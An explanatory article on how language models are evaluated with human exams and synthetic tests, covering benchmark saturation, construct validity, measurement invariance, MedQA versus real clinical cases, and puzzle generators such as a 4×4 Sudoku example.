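# Synthetic Benchmarks for Language Models and the Targeting of Fixed Tests

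## How language models came to be graded with human exams

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers and developers use to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of questions written to test people, such as school science papers, university entrance exams, and practice questions for doctors and lawyers. Others are synthetic, meaning that rules, models or experts produced the questions specifically to test machines. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and regulators use them to judge what it can do.

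### Models, training and scores

A language model takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called parameters, which training sets.

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The pretrained model continues documents well but follows instructions unreliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the developer changes the parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The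 reward can reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It issues a command, such as a web search, receives the result as new text, and continues until it finishes the task or reaches a limit.

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and the grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer passes. Multiple choice is the simplest case. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) includes a typical item, in which the model must choose which of four descriptions is true of bromine at standard temperature and pressure. The correct answer is (B), a red-brown volatile liquid. The grader only has to compare the model's letter with the answer key. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 such items right has an accuracy of 70%, and random guessing would score about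 25%.

Free-form answers take more work to grade. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark with questions from over a hundred subjects. The testers ask the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence level, then have another language model compare the answer with the correct one.

### School exams as a goal for AI

Researchers were setting school exams for machines well before language models could pass them. In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics began the Todai Robot Project. Todai is short for the University of Tokyo, and the robot was software. The team aimed to score highly on the National Center Test, the multiple-choice exam for university applicants, by 2016, and to pass the University of Tokyo's own written exam in 2021. Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's directors, explained the choice in NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?*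 (2013). Computers already did well at chess, shogi and quiz shows, which have clearly defined rules. Miyao thought an entrance exam was a reasonable next step because it is less clearly defined than those games but relies less on common sense than everyday life does, or even an elementary school exam.

The software consisted of separate programs for different subjects. In mathematics, one component translated the text of a problem into formulas and another solved them by computer algebra. The whole system scored 511 out of 950 on the national exam in 2015, an above-average result according to Conn (2015), in *Improving AI's IQ*. A year later Fujitsu (2016), a partner in the project, announced a score of 80 out of 120 on a mock version of the University of Tokyo's mathematics paper. This was a "deviation value" of 76.2 on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, which put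 the program about 2.6 standard deviations above the average candidate. Its deviation value in physics was 59.0, and people still had to help set up the physics simulations.

The team also gave up its main goal on the day of that announcement. Its overall result had barely changed in a year. The Japan Times (2016) reported that Noriko Arai, who led the project, blamed questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

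The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle had a similar project, Aristo, which it launched in 2014 to answer school science questions, such as what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) report in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that the first version scored well below 50% even on fourth-grade exams, and that the best AI system of 2016 scored 59.3% at eighth-grade level. By 2019 Aristo scored 91.6% on New York's Grade 8 exam and above 83% on the Grade 12 exam. The team left out every question that had a diagram or required a written answer, so the Grade 8 score covers only about a quarter of the exam.

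Aristo combined eight solvers. Some searched a body of text for the answer and others reasoned over stored facts, but the two that used the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa contributed most of the score. Pretraining changed the Japanese results too. In 2019 a team from the telecom company NTT scored 185 out of 200 on the national English paper by combining XLNet, another pretrained model, with its own techniques. Without those techniques the score was 154, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*.

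In 2026 a general-purpose chatbot passed the University of Tokyo's entrance exams, a goal the Todai team had given up on. A Tokyo company, LifePrompt, gave ChatGPT that spring's exams, and teachers from a large prep school marked the written answers. ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550 in the science stream, where the best human applicant scored 453, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026).

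Exams appealed mostly for practical reasons. They already existed, so nobody had to write thousands of questions, and they came with answer keys. Miyao mentioned that the Center Test is easy to grade because it has clear right and wrong answers. Exams also covered many subjects. *The impact of AI* (Arai, 2015) distinguishes the project, in which a candidate sits eight papers, from chess or a quiz show, where a system has to do only one thing well. Human scores were available for comparison, since more than half a million school leavers take the Japanese test every year. Clark and colleagues liked that outsiders had written the Regents exams, while AI researchers had made most of the field's other tests. They left open whether a program that reaches its answers differently from people has the skills that the exam tests in them.

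### MMLU and the GPT-4 exam table

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) became the standard exam-style benchmark. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because older tests were so quickly becoming too easy for models. The top models outscored people on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, within a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. Neither benchmark covered most of the subjects a model reads about during pretraining, such as law, medicine or history.

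Students manually gathered 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and questions from undergraduate courses. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric.

To run the test, a program builds a prompt that names the subject, shows up to five solved examples and ends with the new question. It takes as the answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability. GPT-3, at the time OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9% with the solved examples and about 37.7% without them. Its smaller versions did no better than guessing. GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry. People without special training,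 recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. The estimate for experts, 89.8%, is rougher because it uses the 95th percentile of real test-takers where exam statistics existed and an educated guess where they did not.

OpenAI went back to whole exams in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a table of more than thirty exams and contests, most of them with an estimate of where the model would rank among human test-takers. The company took the papers from public materials, wrote separate prompts for multiple-choice and free-response questions, and combined the marks by each exam's published method. It did no training specifically for these exams. A minority of the questions had nevertheless turned up in the training data, so OpenAI also scored every exam without them and reported the lower of the two results. A few rows give an idea of the spread:

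| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 of 400 (about 10th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| SAT Math | 700 of 800 (about 89th) | 590 of 800 (about 70th) |
| AP Biology | 5 of 5 (85th to 100th) | 4 of 5 (62nd to 85th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 (43rd to 59th) | 1 of 5 (0 to 7th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) |
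| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating 392 (below 5th) | rating 260 (below 5th) |

The bar exam result became the famous one because a jump from the bottom tenth of candidates to the top tenth needs no technical explanation. GPT-4's weak results drew less notice. It did no better than its predecessor on AP English Literature and ranked near the bottom in programming contests.

Outsiders had trouble checking the results. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) notes that the exam data behind the table were not available. It also reports a small test in which GPT-4 earned 24 of 40 points on a university algorithms exam, about the same as the average student. Several computer scientists told VentureBeat that exams for people might be poor measures of a machine, partly because a model may have memorised similar questions.

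### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU went from very hard to nearly saturated in a few years. The dates below are when the scores were published.

| Reported | Model | MMLU accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| September 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
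| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| March 2023 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | *GPT-4 Technical Report* |
| August 2026 | Sarvam-105B | 90.6% | Survey of Indian models |

The MMLU score rose by 42.5 points in the two and a half years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The 2026 score, more than three years later, is only 4.2 points higher and does not belong to a leading model. It comes from *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026), which compared models from Indian developers with the global frontier and found no published MMLU score for any of the four frontier models in its sample.

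Harder tests show how far Sarvam-105B is behind the leading models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 78.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, it scored 11.2 and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7, a gap of more than 50 points. MMLU could not show a gap that large, because no model could score more than 9.4 points above Sarvam-105B on it.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number. They take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and ask how large the gap is compared with the statistical noise:

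R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

Here n is the number of items. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top five models have nearly the same score and close to 0 when their scores are far apart. Suppose the best model scored 92% and the fifth best 90% on a test as long as MMLU, which has 14,079 scored items. The noise term would be 3.7 points and the index about 0.75, which falls in the "high" category. If the scores were 90% and 80%, the index would be below 0.01.

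By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study had high or very high saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluation, reports that the share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old.

The count of 29 depends heavily on the formula dividing by √n, where the textbook standard error would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n to keep a few very large benchmarks from looking unsaturated merely because of their size. Dividing by n would make the two-point gap in the example almost six standard errors wide and the index nearly zero. When they tried this on their data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order from most to least saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

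The index also ignores how high the scores are, so it doesn't distinguish five models stuck at 30% from five at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call the low case stagnation, and a better kind of model may end it. Scores near the ceiling have little room to rise, but if the test is valid, they show that the models have learned the task.

Whole exams are reaching the same point. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, the reporter Jung (2026) describes informally testing Claude Opus 5.5 on South Korea's new college entrance exam in November 2026. The model answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly. The free version of ChatGPT got only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions right, so the exam can still distinguish between some systems, but it cannot show whether any model is better than Opus 5.5. Testers need other material for that, and because models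 may eventually answer all of that correctly too, they have to decide both what to use and how long to trust it.

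## What an exam score shows about a machine

A bar exam score is useful as evidence of abilities like advising a client or finding the right precedent. Psychologists call the ability or trait behind a score a construct. Construct validity is how well the score supports conclusions about the construct. It depends on who takes the test, so the same exam can have high validity for law graduates and low validity for language models.

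An exam contains only a small sample of the tasks that matter. Examiners can draw conclusions about the rest because people who do well on the sample usually do well on the rest too. The argument against judging language models by human exams is that a model learns differently from a person and may have different strengths and weaknesses, so this connection may not hold for it. Without separate evidence that it does, a model's score shows little beyond how well the model answers exam questions.

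Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Position* and call on researchers to build tests specifically for AI. They compare a model taking a personality or intelligence test to a robot arm wearing a heart rate monitor, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. The comparison is a little unfair, since everyone knows that a robot has no pulse, while it is an open question which human abilities a model has. Their more careful claim is that someone has to check whether a model has the ability being tested.

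### How exams stand in for a wider ability

*Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams* (Roschelle) explains how test makers establish the connection for people. They write a large bank of questions, try them out on a sample of students, and keep the ones that separate stronger students from weaker ones. They also compare results on the new test with other measures of performance. Researchers have even studied how scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination relate to doctors' long-term professional success, as *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) points out, but all of these data come from people.

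As a side effect, selecting questions this way removes those that everyone answers correctly, because they don't separate test takers. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, built on this point in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014), written when the Aristo project was just starting. He argued that exams test what people find hard and leave out what is obvious to everyone, knowledge that nobody can take for granted in a machine. A physics exam might ask how fast a ball is falling, but not whether a ball is still in its box after someone carries the box into the next room. Davis examined the SAT physics test in some detail and the New York Regents science exam more briefly. He thought exams had the major advantage that the public understands them, and he wrote sample questions to cover some of the missing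 knowledge.

The gaps in exams have changed since 2014, but they exist for the same reason. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by an AI system. A bar exam doesn't check whether candidates invent precedents, because people who know enough law to pass rarely do that by accident.

Exam writers also shape questions around human limits. The AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students that has become a common benchmark for language models, doesn't allow calculators. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that the writers of such an exam choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. This matters little for people, since a student who can solve a problem with easy numbers could solve it with awkward ones and a calculator. But language models have more trouble with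 larger numbers, so their results on the original problems don't predict how they would do if the numbers were larger. A model that can run code avoids much of this difficulty, and its score then reflects the tool as well as the model.

Exams seldom ask the same question in different words, because a person who knows the answer will nearly always give it each time. But language models are sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so Bean and colleagues suggest adding rephrased questions to test for this.

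### The measurement model

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, write the relation between ability and answers as an equation. Sühr and colleagues use a simple linear version:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the mark on item i and ξ is the test-taker's true level of the construct, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept αᵢ is the expected mark for someone with ξ = 0. The loading λᵢ = Cov(Xᵢ, ξ) / Var(ξ) is the number of marks that one extra unit of ξ adds on average. The noise term εᵢ covers everything else that affects the mark, such as a lucky guess. Test makers estimate the intercepts and loadings from a sample of people's answers, then use them to estimate ξ from a new candidate's marks.

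Suppose an exam has two questions worth ten marks each. Ability, ξ, is measured in standard deviations among people, and the average person has ξ = 0. Both questions have an intercept of 5, and their loadings are 2 and 1. Ignoring noise, a person's total is 10 + 3ξ, so a person who scores 13 has an ability of 1. Suppose that for a language model the intercepts are the same but both loadings are half as large. Its total is then 10 + 1.5ξ, so if it scores 13, it has an ability of 2.

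| Test-taker | Total score | Ability implied by 13 marks |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 + 3ξ | 1.0 |
| Model with half the loadings | 10 + 1.5ξ | 2.0 |
| Model with half the loadings and intercepts of 6 | 12 + 1.5ξ | 0.67 |

The human formula underestimates the model in the second row and overestimates it in the third, where the intercepts are also higher, perhaps because the model has seen many similar questions. When the loadings differ, the human formula gives the wrong answer, and nobody knows whether it is too high or too low until someone estimates the model's own intercepts and loadings. Smaller loadings also make the result less certain. If noise adds 1.5 marks to the total, the estimate is off by half a unit for a person and by a whole unit for the model in the second row.

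The condition that rules this out is measurement invariance. People or systems with the same level of the construct must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every ability level y and every group g, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the answers. Once an examiner knows a candidate's ability, learning that the candidate is a program should not change the marks the examiner expects. Sühr and colleagues call this a necessary condition for comparing two populations by their scores. Researchers test it by estimating the equation separately for each group and comparing the results. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only the loadings to match.

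The table is also based on the assumption that ξ exists in the model. Sühr and colleagues use a definition under which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. If no single ability drives the model's marks on both questions, no value of ξ is correct.

Invariance can also fail between two language models. Sühr and colleagues count 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions in MMLU. If the overall score is a simple average over all questions, a model that gains ten percentage points in law gains about 1.3 points overall, while one that loses ten points in chemistry loses about 0.2. Training a model on legal questions would therefore raise its score noticeably, but few people would say the model had become more intelligent in general. The Allen Institute's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, is a method for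 analyzing benchmarks question by question to find which capabilities they measure.

### Comparing human and model answers

Sühr and colleagues examined one item from the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire. The item asks people how far they agree that they are "inventive" and find "clever ways to do things", and is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% (0.60²) of the variation in their answers. The researchers then gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. The loading fell to 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6% of the variation, and the item loaded almost equally on neuroticism (0.24).

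This is weaker evidence than it looks. A loading on this standardised scale depends on how much the trait varies within the sample, and a hundred runs of one model may hardly differ in any trait the model has. Giving one person the questionnaire a hundred times could also produce low loadings, even if the questionnaire works well for comparing people. The researchers had to drop 18 items from the analysis because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. But they also say that the test failed in other setups, including one in which the model answered as a range of personas, and this makes the result harder to dismiss.

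Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three language models on two validated personality questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires don't validly measure similar constructs in the models, and that these constructs may not exist in the models at all. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) instead examines which traits emerge when many different models answer human questionnaires, which avoids comparing a model only with itself. What these questionnaires measure in models matters in practice because, as Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personality Without Persons?*, people already use them to compare AI systems and to support claims about how to govern them.

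But personality questionnaires have no right answers, so an exam might work better. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues tested this with two real exams in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. Differential item functioning is the standard way to look for biased exam questions. An analyst checks whether test-takers from two groups who did equally well on the rest of the exam are equally likely to get a particular question right. Here the two groups were students and chatbots. The study used answers from 931 students on a 22-question chemistry test and from more than 4,800 people on the 40-question mathematics section of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each exam 20 times.

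On the chemistry test, the average scores were similar, at about 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots, but the results on individual questions differed. On a question about conservation of mass, 48% of students and 98% of chatbot runs were correct. On one about gas volumes, 78% of students and 37% of runs were correct. After controlling for overall score with logistic regression, the researchers flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 entrance exam questions. They then repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots. This produced no false alarms on the entrance exam and a few on the chemistry test, mostly on questions that were poor at distinguishing stronger students from weaker ones. One of the ten flagged chemistry questions was of that kind.

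Two chemistry experts examined the flagged questions. The chatbots did better than equally strong students on questions that required applying clear rules or contained a trap based on a common misconception. They did worse on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. Some of this probably comes from the older chatbots, whose results the researchers pooled with those of the newer ones. Six systems answering 20 times each also vary much less than 120 students.

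García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, used newer models and larger exams. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts. The exams were Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best of the 12 configurations answered 94.8% of the 839 questions correctly.

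The researchers also tested whether the same questions were hard for people and for models, and found a correlation of 0.40. They then simulated people and models sharing a single scale of ability, with the models further up it, which gave a correlation of 0.63, with a range from 0.59 to 0.66. Under the simulation's assumptions, greater ability alone doesn't explain the models' results. The models' mistakes also showed no special resemblance to human ones, since a model that was wrong picked the most popular human wrong answer about as often as the researchers' baseline predicted.

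The estimate of 0.40 relies on a fairly small part of the exams. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so only the other 160 show any difference in difficulty for the models. Still, other exams have given similar results. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) looks at using models in place of students to try out new exam questions. Models often preserve much of the human order from easy to hard, though how much varies widely by subject and test. They are worse at showing how hard each question is. In one case the typical error was 1.90 on a scale where the questions ranged only from −2 to 2. On a Brazilian national test with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty.

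### Medical exams and patient records

Different answer patterns would matter less if exam scores still predicted how well models do useful work. Medicine is a good field to check this in because hospitals keep detailed records of real decisions. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models used public benchmarks based on medical exams. The most common was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and asks, for example, for the diagnosis.

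For each question, the researchers took the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large academic medical center to find ten patients whose doctors had named it in their assessment and plan. They tested seven models on both the exam questions and the real cases. The last column below is not in their paper but can be calculated from the other three, because a model's overall accuracy on real cases is a weighted average of its accuracy on cases where it got the matching exam question right and cases where it got it wrong.

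| Model | MedQA accuracy | Accuracy on real cases | After a right MedQA answer | After a wrong MedQA answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
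| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Alaa and colleagues emphasise that a right exam answer raises a model's chance of success on matching real cases only a little above its overall accuracy. The difference between right and wrong answers is larger. Orpomed's chance of success on matching cases is 0.38 after a right answer and about 0.11 after a wrong one, and most of the other models also show a clear gap. A MedQA question therefore gives some information about whether a model can handle similar patients, although part of the gap may exist because some diseases are easier to recognise in any setting.

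The exam is much worse for choosing between models. Llama 3 ranked second to last on MedQA but first on real cases, while GPT-4 ranked second on MedQA and second to last on real cases. The rank correlation across the seven models is about −0.04, so the exam ranking did not predict the clinical one. Seven models are too few to show that this holds generally. GPT-4 also scored lower on the real notes because it often gave no answer, which may have little to do with medical knowledge.

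All of the models did worse on real cases. One likely reason is that a patient doesn't come with a list of possible answers, and accuracy on MedQA fell when the researchers added more options. Real notes also contain many more medical concepts than the exam's patient descriptions, and many of them are irrelevant to the decision. Compared with clinical work, the exam focuses more on diagnosis and less on treatment. The models are old, and newer ones might do much better on the records, but only a new comparison could show whether MedQA ranks them correctly. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals could run such comparisons on their own data and publish only the results, so that they don't have to share patient records.

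### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

A simpler problem with GPT-4's bar exam result was the group it was compared with. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that OpenAI's figure of about the 90th percentile resembled estimates from February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and these repeat takers score well below the general population of candidates.

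Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays among candidates in a July sitting. Among people taking the exam for the first time, he put it at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, and so had qualified or were about to qualify as lawyers, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. This last group is the most relevant for comparing the model with a lawyer.

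The same score could place GPT-4 in the top tenth of candidates or just below the middle, even if the exam measures the same thing in a program as in a person. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

### How often benchmark designers check validity

Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmark creators handle construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, most from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the paper's claims.

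Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers were fairly generous in counting authors who merely suggested that their design captured what users want. Human baselines appeared in 32.4% of the papers. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers usually could not tell whether one model had really beaten another.

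Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and some such tasks, taken from human software work, have turned out to be flawed. Exam-style questions and other tasks that represent real ones appeared in 36.9%. The paper doesn't make clear how many benchmarks took their questions directly from human exams. It gives 38.2% in one place as the share using "human exams and other pre-existing sources", and in another as the share reusing earlier benchmarks or exams.

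Many of these judgements were difficult. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Other reviewers could easily have produced different exact percentages. Even so, a large share of the field's published benchmarks came with no evidence that they measured what they were named after.

### What exams are still good for

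Even if the validity argument is right, an exam score can still help predict how well a model will do at another task. The score only has to correlate with performance on that task across models. It doesn't have to measure the same trait in models as it does in people. If models with more expensive pretraining are better at both answering chemistry questions and writing code, a chemistry exam will help predict which model writes better code, even if the two tasks have little in common.

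Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes an analysis of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks, using data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. A model's score on one of these tests is therefore a reasonable guide to its scores on the others. It is probably a weaker guide for comparing two leading models, because much of the correlation in such a broad sample may come from the difference between weak and strong models.

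Sühr and colleagues reply that a common factor might just be the amount of computing power used in pretraining. This is a good objection to calling the factor intelligence, but we can still use the factor to make predictions. The objection also suggests that those predictions will fail when a developer finds a way to raise the exam score without improving the rest of the model. MedQA also shows that benchmarks can agree with one another but not with results from a hospital.

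Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. Later work found that such rankings are stable only if the models had the same training data. Companies train their language models on different data, so the image results offer only limited support for using benchmarks to rank them.

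Human results also make a score easier to understand. An accuracy of 70% could be impressive or poor, and it helps to know that the average candidate gets 50%, as long as the reader doesn't assume that the model has the candidate's other abilities. Results for individual questions are even more useful. The Spanish and Israeli researchers could find where models and people differ because human candidates had already taken the same exams. A test written for machines has no such data unless its designers recruit people to take it, and it can be difficult to find enough qualified people when the questions are very hard.

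## How a test is built for machines

A synthetic test consists of items created for testing machines. The items can come from a set of rules, a language model or human experts, but not from exams for people or from work that people had already done for another purpose. Because the definition depends only on where the items came from, a multiple-choice chemistry question can be synthetic, and so can a programming task that looks like ordinary work.

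Designers of a synthetic test start without the data that an exam board collects from students, so they need another way to establish the correct answers and how hard each item is. The five main kinds of synthetic test differ mostly in how designers get the answers.

| Kind of item | Method | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-generated | A program draws a puzzle at random | A solver program |
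| Template | A program changes the names and numbers in an existing question | A formula attached to the template |
| Invented world | A program makes up people and facts, then questions about them | The program's own list of facts |
| Model-written | A language model writes a question, often from a textbook | The same model or a second one, with some checks by people |
| Expert-written | A specialist writes a new question or task | The specialist's answer, or a grader the specialist writes |

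Templates are a borderline case, because the question they start from may itself come from an exam.

### A puzzle generator, step by step

A generator is a program that produces new items and their correct answers from a random seed. The seed is a number that determines all the program's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same item. For example, a generator could produce small Sudokus, where the task is to fill a 4×4 grid with the digits 1 to 4 so that every row, every column and every 2×2 corner block contains each digit once.

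1. The tester chooses the size of the grid and the number of digits to show at first, here four, and gives the program a seed.
2. The program uses the seed to pick a completed grid. Suppose its rows are 3142, 2413, 1324 and 4231.
3. It picks four digits to show, which happen to be the two 3s in the top half and the two 2s in the bottom half.
4. A solver looks for every way to complete the grid. It tries a digit in an empty cell, continues, and goes back whenever it reaches a contradiction. Here it finds four solutions. The remaining 2s and 3s can each go in only one place, but the 1s and 4s can trade places in the top half, in the bottom half, or in both.
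5. Because the answer is not unique, the program shows another digit and runs the solver again. Showing the 1 in the first row leaves two solutions, and showing the 1 in the third row leaves one.
6. The program inserts the puzzle into a standard set of instructions and saves the completed grid as the answer.

The finished puzzle looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
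| Row 1 | 3 | 1 | · | · |
| Row 2 | · | · | · | 3 |
| Row 3 | 1 | · | 2 | · |
| Row 4 | · | 2 | · | · |

The grader only has to compare 16 digits. Without the check in step 4, it would have marked three of the four valid solutions as wrong. Some puzzles have several solutions, such as placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. For those, the generator can save all the solutions or the grader can check the reply against the rules.

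The tester can make the puzzle harder by hiding more digits or using a larger grid. Grid size also determines whether a model could memorise the test. There are 288 completed 4×4 grids, since the first corner block can hold the digits in 24 ways and each of these leaves 12 ways to fill the rest. Each of the 16 cells can be visible or hidden, which gives 65,536 patterns per grid and at most 18,874,368 puzzles in total, or fewer once the ambiguous ones are removed. A developer could easily generate them all and train a model on them.

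A model can't realistically pass a test of ordinary 9×9 Sudoku by memorising grids. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed grids, and each gives at least one puzzle. If a developer trained a model on a trillion of them, which would take about 81 terabytes for the digits alone, the chance that the generator then picked one of those grids would be about 1.5 in ten billion. Many grids are equivalent, for example because one becomes the other when all the 1s and 2s are swapped, and counting equivalent grids only once leaves about 5.5 billion. But a model would have to recognise the equivalence to use a memorised grid, and that is probably harder than solving the puzzle.

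These numbers assume that the program can generate every grid. A program that accepts only 32-bit seeds can produce at most about 4.3 billion different items, however many puzzles exist. If the tester always uses the same seed, the program produces an ordinary fixed test.

### What a difficulty curve shows

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates problems for 44 tasks with 117 variations. The 29 easy tasks include sorting and arithmetic, the five medium ones are number sequences, and the ten hard ones include Sudoku, graph colouring and the Tower of Hanoi. Solvers check that each puzzle has only one answer or list all its valid answers. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

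According to the paper, every task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances, and the hard tasks have more than 10³⁰. Srivastava and colleagues assume that no training set contains more than 10¹² items, so the chance that a new item matches one in the training set is below one in a thousand. For an easy task with 1,000 items, this bound allows up to about one match, although a real training set would never consist entirely of instances of one task. The hard tasks have a far larger margin, except at their smallest settings, such as the 4×4 Sudoku. All the experiments used the same seed, 42, which makes the results reproducible, but anyone who runs the public code with that seed should get the same puzzles.

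The researchers tested 101 language models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a few of them.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with tools) | 97.3 | 81.7 | 71.7 |
| o3 | 97.3 | 82.3 | 61.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3 | 75.3 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4 | 77.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5 | 46.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.8 | 46.5 | 27.2 |

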